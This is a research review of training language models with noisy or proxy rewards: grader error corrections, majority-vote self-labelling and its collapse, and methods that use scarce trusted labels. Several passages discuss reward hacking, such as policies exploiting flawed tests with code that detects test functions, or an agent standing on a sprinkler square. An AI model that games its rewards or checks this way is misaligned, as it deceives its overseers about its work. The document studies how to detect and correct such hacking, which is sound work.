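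In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that tolerance for wrong labels depends heavily on the model and the subject. They replaced some of the correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, performance in most settings stayed close to performance with clean labels, and Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on math and science. Once half the labels were wrong, results got worse for Qwen on graph problems, which are rarer in pretraining data, and for Llama on math.

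Rahman and colleagues found more tolerance than Zhu and Kang, who measured some loss at every noise level. One likely reason is that Rahman and colleagues used only problems the model had solved in at least one of 16 attempts, so it was capable of solving all of them.

Llama's training reward hardly changed with the share of wrong labels, which suggests that the model was memorizing them. Rahman and colleagues found that in the models that failed, the reasoning steps often didn't support the answers. After they trained Llama3.2-3B on mathematical text and worked-out reasoning, it learned under noisy rewards too. A policy's tolerance for noise therefore depends partly on its earlier training, and a figure measured on Qwen may not apply to another model.

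### Which errors leave lasting damage

Repeated errors aren't always worse than random ones. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the grader rejected correct answers that used a common marker for equations. The models stopped using the marker and reached about the same final accuracy as with an accurate grader. Random errors also mainly delayed learning.

Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. When the grader accepted answers that were close to correct, by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed. Almost all attempts then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues found that one lopsided pattern of errors caused a collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. A grader with a lower overall error rate can therefore be worse for training.

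Random noise can also leave a lasting gap in accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with random errors in the rewards. More attempts per problem should have averaged out the errors, but the gap persisted even with much more computation.

The KL penalty is one possible cause of such gaps, because noise weakens the reward's effect but not the penalty's. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a fixed penalty, random noise lowers the policy's final accuracy, so longer training can't close the gap.

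### Correcting rewards with measured error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues propose measuring the grader's error rates on trusted examples and then adjusting its rewards. If ρ⁺ is the share of bad outputs it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of good outputs it rejects, the corrected reward is

(observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

The denominator is Youden's index, J. One reward model, a trained grader of math answers, had measured error rates of ρ⁺ = 0.216 and ρ⁻ = 0.324, so J is 0.46. An accepted output gets a reward of 0.784/0.46, or 1.70, and a rejected one gets −0.47. Good outputs average 0.676 × 1.70 − 0.324 × 0.47, which is 1, and bad outputs average 0. The rewards are therefore correct on average, although the errors still add noise.

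Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction when it normalizes the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that accurate rewards would have had. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In that variant, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 2.17 in the example. A developer could get the same effect by multiplying the learning rate by 2.17 and the KL penalty by 0.46.

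The two error rates have to come from the trusted data. For GSM8K, the researchers set aside 20% of the training set, about 1,494 examples, and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. With 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, the standard error of J is about 0.02. With only ten of each, as the software company might have after 20 reviews, it would be about 0.20, too large to be of much use when J is 0.46. Altered answers may also be easier to spot than the policy's own mistakes, in which case the measured ρ⁺ would be too low.

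The largest reported gain with a real reward model was for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, two models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points. In a control run, using the corrected rewards with GRPO's usual normalization should have had no effect, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. That drop probably reflects variation between runs, and only two of the eight gains with real reward models are larger, so the smaller gains may also reflect such variation. Still, all eight results are positive, which would be unlikely by chance.

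Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a similar *backward* correction and a *forward* correction that needs only ρ⁻. The forward correction weights each output's update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with accurate rewards. For example, weights of ρ⁻ for accepted outputs and ρ⁻ − 1 for rejected ones average 0 for good outputs and −J for bad ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and that the forward one is more stable under heavy noise. Egashira and colleagues say the correction effectively changes the learning rate.

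Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half the answers wrong and gave it the true error rates, so it didn't have to estimate them. Neither it nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat plain GRPO, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. On the database queries, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

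A single pair of error rates, like the single matrix in Gold Loss Correction, can't be used to identify which questions have bad answer keys. As long as J is positive, an accepted output still gets a higher corrected reward than a rejected one, so on those questions the right answer still gets a lower reward than the wrong answer in the key. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for different types or difficulties of question. That could help if the errors cluster in recognizable groups, but each group would need enough trusted examples.

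## Can a few graded problems anchor a model that grades itself?

When most questions have no answer key, a developer can create one from the model's own answers. The model answers each question several times, in effect voting, and training rewards every attempt that gives the most common answer. That answer is a *pseudo-label*, a label the model produces for itself, and the resulting proxy reward takes very little effort to produce. In *Spurious Rewards*, this kind of reward raised a math model's score almost as much as accurate rewards did. The model in that paper voted only once, before training, and the pseudo-labels stayed fixed. More often, the model votes again at every training step, so each update changes which answers the next vote will reward.

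### How a wrong majority strengthens itself

If the most common answer to a question is right, the vote rewards exactly the right attempts, and its Youden's index on that question is 1. If the most common answer is wrong, attempts that give it earn 1 and the right attempts earn nothing, so the index is negative. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, and its margin in the next vote grows.

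He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how quickly this can happen. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. Suppose each round of training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, measured from the policy at the start of that round. The odds, p/(1 − p), are then multiplied by e^(1/β) each round. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds.

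Real updates move the policy only part of the way in each round, but p still approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and gaining probability. The calculation doesn't depend on whether that answer is right. The policy ends up repeating the answer it gave most often at the start.

Experiments on single problems gave similar results. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 math problems, with a related reward for confident outputs. After 100 passes, the model's most likely answer had switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

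### When training collapses

When models trained on about 17,000 math problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer at first matched or beat rewarding the real answers on three competition tests. Later, the majority reward kept rising while the reward's accuracy and the test scores fell. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem, but results eventually got worse under nearly every setting. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

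Other self-generated rewards failed differently. Rewarding the total probability of an output made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty about the next token led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize a few answers without changing much elsewhere. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. They also trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, and the model still improved on other tests. Some of the early gain from voting therefore seems to depend little on whether the votes are right.

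The starting model also affects whether and when training collapses. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200, but another 1.5B Qwen model that had already trained on worked-out reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse when trained on voting also tended to gain more from training with real answers.

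### Why random labels help so little

The simplest way to anchor such a model is to use the true reward on questions with known answers and a majority-vote reward on the rest. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured average accuracy on six math tests. Training on 1,000 labeled questions alone gave 39.4%. Adding 3,000 unlabeled questions gave 39.2% when they were graded by majority vote and 40.0% when they were graded with a reward for low uncertainty.

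Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found much the same with a larger labeled share. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,400 math questions, using true labels for a random 20% and majority votes for the rest. The model scored 35.5%, compared with 36.5% when trained on majority votes alone and 44.6% with true labels for every question. Adding the majority-vote questions made the model worse than training on the labeled 20% alone.

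Wrong majority votes were the main cause of the instability. When Wang and colleagues used the answer key to remove every question whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable.

Trusted labels on randomly chosen questions don't prevent this, partly because they leave most of the wrong majority votes in place. Suppose the majority is right on 60% of questions. Labeling a random fifth of all questions corrects a fifth of the wrong votes, so the share of questions with wrong labels falls only from 40% to 32%. Training keeps strengthening the wrong answer on that 32%. What the model learns from the labeled questions may carry over to these, but the model already favors the wrong answer on them.

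This leaves a developer two ways to do better: to train only on the votes that are probably right, or to use the labels where wrong votes do the most damage.

### Choosing votes by their history

Yang and colleagues' method, TRAPO, uses the labeled questions to decide which votes to trust. On each pass through the data, the model answers every question eight times. TRAPO records the share of answers that are correct for each labeled question and the share that agree with the majority for each unlabeled one. During the first several passes, it updates the model only on the labeled questions while building a history of these shares for every question.

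TRAPO then averages the histories of the labeled questions and measures how closely each unlabeled question's history resembles that average. It uses *cosine similarity*, which compares the shapes of two lists of numbers regardless of their overall size. TRAPO trains on the most similar 10% of unlabeled questions, plus any others above a fixed threshold, using the majority answer as the label. It adds the chosen questions' histories to the average for later comparisons.

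The idea is that if the model is really learning to solve an unlabeled question, its votes should converge at about the same pace as its accuracy on labeled ones improves. This similarity in pace is somewhat informative, since the model was over 40 percentage points more accurate on the most similar tenth of unlabeled questions than on the least similar tenth.

It is less clear why the published rule is selective. Suppose the labeled average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). An unlabeled question with the history (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) has a similarity of almost 1, one that stays at 0.5 has 0.93, and one that falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.3 still has 0.73. All three would pass the paper's reported thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, so the code may differ from the formula.

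| Training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unlabeled, best self-generated reward | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labeled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, TRAPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labeled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled, TRAPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labeled | 45.5% |

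The fairest comparison is between the two runs on 4,000 questions. Training with labels for all of them scored only half a point higher than TRAPO with 1,000 labels, so the selected votes provided most of the benefit that the other 3,000 labels would have.

The last two rows are more striking but harder to interpret. The difference of 0.1 points is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.4 points in the smaller setting. TRAPO scored lower on two tests, AIME 2024 and AMC, despite the abstract's claim that it won on every test. The runs also trained for different numbers of passes. Ordinary training took about 25 hours on 4,000 labeled questions and 57 hours on 45,000, so each question in the smaller set got about five times as much computation. Yang and colleagues point out that many passes over a small dataset can beat fewer passes over a large one, so more training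 on the 45,000 labels might have given a higher score.

The first 1,000 labels alone raised accuracy from 19.0% to 39.4%, though some of that gain probably came from learning the expected answer format. The other results in the table concern the last six percentage points of accuracy.

### Share of labels or number of questions?

Yang and colleagues also varied the labeled share and the total number of questions:

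| Total questions | 12.5% labeled | 25% labeled | 50% labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| 2,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% | 41.5% |
| 4,000 | 41.7% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 16,000 | 44.1% | 45.6% | 45.9% |

The labeled share of the questions predicts accuracy poorly in these results. In three runs with 500 labels each, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 41.0% to 41.7% as a larger pool of unlabeled questions to choose from reduced the labeled share from 50% to 25% to 12.5%. With 16,000 questions, raising the number of labels from 2,000 to 8,000 added only 1.8 points of accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the labeled share made no clear difference.

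More unlabeled questions help only if the method filters out most of them. With 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled questions, training on the most similar 30% of the unlabeled ones gave 41.8%, while a random 30% gave 39.7%. The most similar 70% gave 39.8%, and all of them gave 39.2%.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that extends the bound from Ben-David and colleagues to unlabeled questions. One term in their bound shrinks as more of the model's attempts agree. But the proof uses the share of attempts that agree to estimate the share that are right, and this estimate fails when the majority is wrong, which is the case that leads to collapse. The evidence for TRAPO therefore comes from its experiments.

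### Choosing votes by the model's internal state

Some of the same researchers later found that TRAPO leaves out most of the useful votes. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it on Qwen3-8B-Base with 10% of the questions labeled. It selected only 12.3% of the correct votes available, though 81.8% of the votes it selected were correct. Its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 43.2% for simply mixing true and majority rewards. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRAPO reached 39.1% and simple mixing 40.8%. Zhu and colleagues blame the comparison with an average history, because the average rises smoothly while progress on a single question often goes up and down.

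GeoMin instead uses the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. It takes the hidden state at the end of each attempt and keeps only its direction. It then uses the labeled questions to estimate the average direction for right attempts and for wrong ones, and how widely each group spreads around its average.

An unlabeled question gets a high score if the attempts that gave the majority answer lie closer to the correct group and the other attempts closer to the incorrect group. GeoMin fits two bell curves to the scores and trains on the questions that more likely belong to the curve with the higher average.

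Before training, the directions of right and wrong attempts overlap too much for this to work. GeoMin therefore trains on only labeled questions for the first 100 of its 400 steps. It also triples the advantages on questions where right and wrong attempts are hard to tell apart.

With 10% of questions labeled, 89.5% of the selected votes were right, and GeoMin found 88.5% of the right votes. Average accuracy on the six math tests rose with the labeled share:

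| Labeled share | GeoMin's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 44.2% |
| 5% | 46.9% |
| 10% | 47.9% |
| 20% | 48.4% |

Ordinary training with every question labeled gave 46.7%. GeoMin did better with 5% of the labels, but the fully labeled run didn't triple the advantages on hard-to-separate questions as GeoMin did. When Zhu and colleagues left out the stage with unlabeled questions, GeoMin's score at the 10% share fell by 1.7 points to 46.2%. That is still well above TRAPO and half a point below full labeling. More than half of GeoMin's 4.1-point lead over TRAPO thus seems to come from better use of the labeled questions.

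### Choosing which questions to label

TRAPO and GeoMin start with a fixed set of labeled questions. Wang and colleagues instead choose which questions to label during training, after seeing the model's attempts. They measure a label's value by how much it would change the update. For each question, they compute the GRPO advantages once with the majority answer as the label and once with the true answer. The label's value is the distance between the two lists of advantages.

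In one example, a model answers a question eight times. Two attempts give 3, two give 4, one gives 10, one gives 6, and two give no answer. The vote picks 3, but the right answer is 6. When the reward comes from the vote, each 3 has an advantage of +1.73 and every other attempt has −0.58. When it comes from the true label, the 6 has +2.65 and every other attempt has −0.38. The distance between the two lists of advantages is 4.41.

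If the majority is right, the distance is zero, because the label changes nothing. If the right answer never appears, the distance is 2.83, because the label removes a bad update but provides no good one. The distance is greatest, at 5.66, when the majority is wrong and every other attempt is right. The measure therefore favors questions that the model sometimes gets right but usually gets wrong.

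The distance can't be computed before someone supplies the label, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it. One small network uses the hidden states, the split of answers and the lengths of the attempts to estimate the chance that the majority is right. The 10% to 25% of questions with the highest estimates keep their majority labels, and CARE shrinks their advantages in proportion to the remaining doubt. A second network predicts how many of the other attempts are right, which gives an expected distance for each remaining question. CARE selects the questions with the largest expected distances for labeling, up to 20% of the total, and skips the rest. Each new label also helps train the two networks.

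The table shows average accuracy on math tests and on logic puzzles.

| Model and task | Votes only | 20% random labels, votes for the rest | CARE, 20% labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, math | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, math | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, math | 26.3% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 30.1% |
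| Qwen3-4B, logic | 26.3% | 29.6% | 85.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 9.4% | 10.5% | 91.0% | 92.7% |

Labeling the questions with the most divided answers did about as well as random labeling on math, but on the logic puzzles it cut the 4B model's accuracy to 12.8%.

Choosing the right questions to label wasn't enough either. Wang and colleagues tested a version that used the answer key to find the questions with the largest true distances, but kept the majority votes on all the others. The 8B model trained this way scored 39.5% on math, four points below CARE, which used estimated distances but skipped most of the doubtful votes. For a company with few verdicts, choosing which proxy rewards to ignore may matter as much as choosing what to review.

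The 20% budget could have provided labels for as many as 40% of the questions, or nearly 7,000, because training went through them twice and chose which ones to label afresh each time. CARE also needs each label before it can make the next update. That was easy in the experiment because the answers already existed. The software company would have to pause training while its engineers reviewed patches, or use verdicts on patches from an older version of the policy.

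### How far this carries over

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as answers to math problems. Two correct patches for the same bug rarely contain the same code, so the company could instead group patches by how they behave on a set of inputs. But the largest group might still reflect a common misreading of the bug report.

The tests also cover few models. All have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most are from the Qwen family, which responds unusually strongly to weak rewards. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TRAPO raised accuracy from 17.1% to 20.7%, while voting alone reached 19.5%. Yang and colleagues recommend their method mainly for models that already learn well from the labeled data.

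One result suggests that labels in one subject can improve a model's performance in others. Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labeled math questions with 1,000 unlabeled questions from other fields. A model trained on this mix with TRAPO scored 56.9% on tests of science and general knowledge, compared with 53.4% for the best method without labels and 57.8% with all 2,000 questions labeled.

The reported budgets leave out some of the trusted data. Yang and colleagues used a separate validation set to pick the best version of the model from each run, and Wang and colleagues also aim for the best version instead of the last. Picking the best version hides much of the damage from a late collapse, but identifying it requires trusted answers. A company with 20 verdicts would have to use some of them for this.

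The biggest difference is that when a model's majority vote is wrong, its attempts often disagree, which is a useful warning. A flawed test suite or a learned judge (a model trained to score outputs) can approve the same exploit every time. As the policy learns the exploit, its pass rate may rise just as it would if it were learning to fix bugs, so a method like TRAPO could select the examples where the policy uses the exploit. GeoMin might do better if exploits and honest patches produce different hidden states and the engineers have labeled enough of both, but Zhu and colleagues tested it only with majority votes.

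In the closest experiment, He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to number puzzles. The reward from these self-checks became less accurate over about the first 200 steps as the policy exploited the checker, then its accuracy recovered to above one half. The true reward kept rising throughout. These puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, which isn't always true of patches. Even so, the smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested.

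## Is it better to correct the proxy than to mix the two rewards?

When the two rewards are mixed, an engineer's verdict affects only one patch and the group it belongs to, so exploits that nobody reviews keep their full reward. Trusted data can do more if it changes how training treats outputs that no expert has seen. The software company could use its verdicts to adapt a policy already trained on the tests, to correct the test reward, or only to decide how hard to optimize that reward. The number of verdicts it needs depends largely on how much they have to determine, from the behavior of a whole network in the first case to a single number in the last.

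### Learning from the proxy first

In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) use a medical example to ask when plentiful judgments from trainees can reduce the number needed from experts. Two graduate students report waking up with headaches. A trainee doctor blames stress and recommends painkillers, while an experienced doctor knows that morning headaches can have a serious cause and orders a blood test. The trainee gave the wrong advice but rightly treated the two patients as the same kind of case, so an expert has to correct the advice only once for that kind.

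The theorem compares two policies, one that fits the trainees' preferences perfectly and one that fits the experts'. For every question, each policy gives a probability distribution over answers. The theorem needs four conditions:

1. Both policies group questions in the same way. Two questions get identical distributions from the proxy policy exactly when they get identical distributions from the true policy.
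2. The proxy policy uses every distribution that the true policy uses, though perhaps for the wrong questions. The trainee knows what a blood test is but not when to order one.
3. A short list of D numbers is enough to describe all these distributions.
4. If the proxy policy treats two questions almost alike, the true policy doesn't treat them very differently.

Under the first condition, the proxy policy's answer to a question determines the right answer, even when the two differ. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true policy can then reuse most of the proxy policy. An encoder maps each question to a position in a D-dimensional space, and a decoder maps each position to a distribution over answers. The true policy needs only a small *adapter* between them to move each position to the correct one. The developer trains the encoder and decoder on proxy data, freezes them, and trains the adapter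 on trusted data.

With the adapter, the number of trusted examples that guarantees an error of at most ε grows roughly as (C/ε)^D, where C depends on how abruptly the policy's answers can change. Without proxy data, the exponent is the dimension of a general-purpose representation of questions, which is much larger. If C/ε were 10 in both cases, going from ten dimensions to two would cut this factor from 10 billion to 100. But fewer examples than either bound gives might be enough, so the real reduction could be far smaller. The proof also assumes that the first stage learned the encoder and decoder perfectly.

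In an example on their conference poster, Zhu and colleagues use a proxy that ranks three answers correctly but gives them much closer probabilities than the expert does. The expert policy gives probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the proxy policy gives about 49%, 31% and 20%. This proxy meets the conditions, but because its ranking is correct, it is a much easier case than an exploitable proxy.

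An exploit can break the first condition. For example, training on the tests might teach the policy to answer many different bug reports with the same trick, such as code that detects the test functions. The engineers want a different fix for each bug, and no adapter can turn one position into several fixes. The second condition also fails if the trick has replaced some kind of genuine fix on every bug. If the policy's answers to different bugs are nearly but not exactly identical, the fourth condition may still hold, but C becomes very large, and when D is 5, doubling C multiplies the bound by 32.

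Zhu and colleagues suggest using the conditions to decide whom to hire as cheap raters. They expect medical students to meet the conditions, but not crowd workers without medical training or raters who might be adversarial.

### Repairing the reward where it fails

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which adds a correction learned by a neural network to the proxy reward. Unlike a corruption matrix, which applies average error rates, the network can correct the reward for some actions without changing it for others.

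In one test, an agent has to water tomatoes on a grid. The proxy rewards tomatoes that look watered, and standing on a sprinkler square makes them look watered when they aren't. A policy trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. PBRR pairs runs of this policy with runs of a *reference policy*, which is safe but waters only three of the tomatoes, and collects a preference between the runs in each pair. It uses these preferences to update its correction to the proxy, trains a new policy on the corrected reward, and repeats the comparison.

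A preference alone doesn't determine which reward to change. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a sprinkler run and 3 to a reference run, and the person prefers the reference run. The correction could raise the 3 above 10 or lower the 10 below 3. PBRR favors lowering the 10, because it penalizes changes to the preferred run's reward. It also penalizes any change to pairs the proxy already ranked correctly. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed both penalties, the correction raised the reward for the reference policy's moves, and the agent learned to copy those moves instead of looking for the other tomatoes.

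In each round, PBRR samples the same number of runs from both policies and asks for a preference on every possible pair:

| Task | Runs from each policy | Preferences per round | Preferences in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Merging traffic | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Giving insulin | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, PBRR did better than learning a reward from scratch on every task except traffic, where the two were about equal. Learning from scratch was also less stable. After 1,800 preferences on the tomato task, it still produced an agent that kept returning to a single tomato, because the learned reward function rewarded every visit, not just the first.

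These are large numbers for a method meant to save feedback, and the preferences came from the true reward function instead of people. People would be slow to compare thousands of pairs of simulated pandemics. However, the counts overstate how much independent information the method used, because 361 preferences came from only 38 runs. A reviewer who could reliably score each run would need to score only those 38.

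*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) describes an earlier method that corrected the rewards on three tasks with only a handful of rated runs. The user also explained each rating, which made it more informative, but this feedback was simulated too.

Choosing informative comparisons was as important as the form of the correction. A rival method learned a correction by comparing the proxy-trained policy's runs only with each other. On the tomato task, every run went toward the sprinkler, and the best ones passed a few tomatoes on the way. The method learned to reward that route and never explored the rest of the grid. PBRR avoided this problem by comparing the proxy-trained policy's runs with those of a reference policy. The reference policy didn't have to be good, since PBRR matched or beat its rivals even when the reference was randomly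 initialized.

For the software company, a correction could replace many reviews. The threshold is the same as for random reviews, so in the running example the correction has to remove the reward from over 20% of exploits. If it also removes the reward from 10% of honest patches that pass, the threshold rises to 28%. But instead of checking that share of patches themselves, the engineers only have to label enough exploits for a program to recognize the rest.

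Correcting the proxy works best if the exploits look alike. On hard bugs, the correction has to catch nearly all the exploits, so a few unusual ones could defeat it.

### Showing the policy a better action

Instead of just rejecting a patch, an engineer could supply a better one by rewriting the faulty line. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, studied this kind of feedback in video games and simulated driving. Their labeler watched a short stretch of play and could name a better action for one moment in it. Labels covered at most 1% of the agent's moves.

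The agent estimates the value of every action and takes the highest-valued one. Training on a correction raises the suggested action's value until it exceeds that of every alternative by a set margin. If the suggested action has a value of 2, the best alternative 3, and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 1.5. The agent then trains on the proxy reward, which spreads the correction's effect to the moves leading up to that moment. During this stage, it also keeps training on the corrections and uses its own earlier choices as pseudo-labels for unlabeled moments.

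The method is still a mixture in one sense, since its objective adds a proxy term to a correction term. The table shows average scores with the larger of two label budgets. The score for corrections alone is from the better of two methods.

| Game | Proxy alone | Corrections alone | Both | Labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
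| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

With the smaller budget, the combination scored 17,863 on Hero, below the proxy alone. The games also provide little evidence about exploitable rewards, because the simulated labelers were agents trained on the same proxy. Their corrections mostly helped new agents learn faster what the proxy already rewarded.

The driving task is a better test because the labeler had trained on a different reward. One of the proxies gave 2 points for high speed and took away only 1 for a crash. With 1,500 corrections, agents trained on various flawed proxies came close to the labeler's driving, while training on the proxies alone gave unstable results. In a small study with human labelers, the proxy only penalized crashes. Agents trained on this proxy and fewer than 500 corrections had a crash rate of 22%, compared with 41% for agents that only imitated the corrections.

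The agents still performed well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random actions. When half were random, the agents did much better than the labeler, because the proxy reward offset some of the bad corrections. Corrections are especially useful on hard bugs, where GRPO may have no successful patch to reinforce, but an engineer needs longer to write one than to reject a patch.

### Looking where the model and the proxy disagree

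In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) repair a learned reward model for a language model, using examples where the two models conflict. The language model generates several responses to each prompt. A response's conflict score is the absolute difference between its reward model score and its log-probability under the language model, each standardized across those responses. For example, a response 2 standard deviations above average in reward and 1 below average in log-probability has a conflict score of 3.

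In one example, a prompt asks how to hide the disposal of toxic chemicals. The language model gives a harmful response a low probability, but the reward model scores it highly because the reward model's training did not cover environmental harm. Liu and colleagues send such cases for outside feedback, retrain the reward model on that feedback, and then train the policy on the corrected reward.

They tested this on safety and helpfulness, using other models in place of human reviewers. The table gives the best setting for each task. Lower safety scores and higher helpfulness scores are better.

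| Feedback used to repair the reward | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random examples | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Same number of high-conflict examples | −2.90 | 3.36 |

High-conflict examples beat random ones in every comparison. Liu and colleagues also found that a stricter conflict threshold gave better results with fewer examples, which they attribute to the selection. But random selection also improved when they reduced the number of examples to match, with its safety score improving from 2.27 to −0.64. The selection rule can't explain that improvement, so something else in the runs must have changed the results, and the exact size of the benefit from choosing high-conflict examples is uncertain.

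The method assumes that the original language model is strong enough for its agreement with the reward model to be evidence that the reward is right. If both favor the same exploit, the method won't flag it. An exploit that starts out rare may be easy to find, but its conflict score falls as training makes it more likely. PBRR doesn't have this problem, because it compares the current policy with a separate reference policy.

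### Using trusted data to set the strength of optimization

Trusted data can also limit the effect of the proxy's mistakes without correcting them. *Best-of-n* is a simple way to optimize a reward without training, in which n outputs are sampled from a model and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Increasing n strengthens the optimization, which usually improves the true reward at first, but it also raises the chance of selecting an output whose proxy score is far too high.

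Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, which uses paired proxy and true scores to find the best n. It first converts each proxy score to a percentile, u. The highest of n random percentiles has density n·u^(n−1), so if r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward is

R(n) = ∫ r(u) n u^(n−1) du,

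with u running from 0 to 1. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the slope of R is zero.

Suppose the true reward equals u up to the 90th percentile, and everything above it is an exploit worth nothing. Then R(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.9^(n+1), which is 0.405 for a single output, peaks at 0.492 when n is 3, and falls to 0.285 when n is 10. The calibration can detect the drop only if the trusted data include outputs from the top tenth. If the company reviewed 20 random patches, there would be a 12% chance that none came from the top tenth, and the calibration would then give no reason to stop increasing n.

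R has at most one turning point if r(u) changes direction at most once. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that this holds for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 between the 80th and 95th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. R is then 0.50 at n = 8, 0.10 at n = 100 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. When r(u) changes direction more than once, HedgeTune may find a turning point that isn't the best setting.

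A softer version of best-of-n chooses among the n outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). Setting λ to 0 ignores the proxy, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In an experiment where the proxy misranked only the top 5% of outputs, tuning λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Khalaf and colleagues had 60,000 responses to one prompt for this experiment, and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts for their tests with trained reward models. They show that the right λ exists and can be calculated, but they don't show that a few verdicts are enough to find it.

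Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use much less trusted data. They weight the model's own log-probability as well as the proxy score, and can add scores from other models. To calibrate the weights, they sample several answers to each of 200 questions and mark every answer right or wrong. They then adjust the weights step by step to raise the average true reward of the answers the rule selects.

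The first test of this calibration used multiple-choice science questions and proxies that were wrong at chosen rates. Without a proxy, the model was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% if it always gave its most likely answer. Calibration gave accurate proxies a lot of weight and gave more weight to the model when the proxy was mediocre. When the proxy was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the level of guessing, its weight became negative, which made it useful as a sign of which answers to avoid. A restricted version that resembles HedgeTune didn't allow negative weights, so it could only ignore such a proxy.

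On grade-school math, Wang and colleagues combined the scores of four language models. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the answers, choosing the answer with the highest calibrated score raised accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%. The best uncalibrated choice reached 59.4%, so calibration added 3.4 points. When the stronger Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers, the calibrated choice reached 84.3% and the best uncalibrated choice reached 84.5%. Phi-3.5-mini scored 81.5% without selection, so a developer would have gained more by switching models than by calibrating the weights for Gemma.

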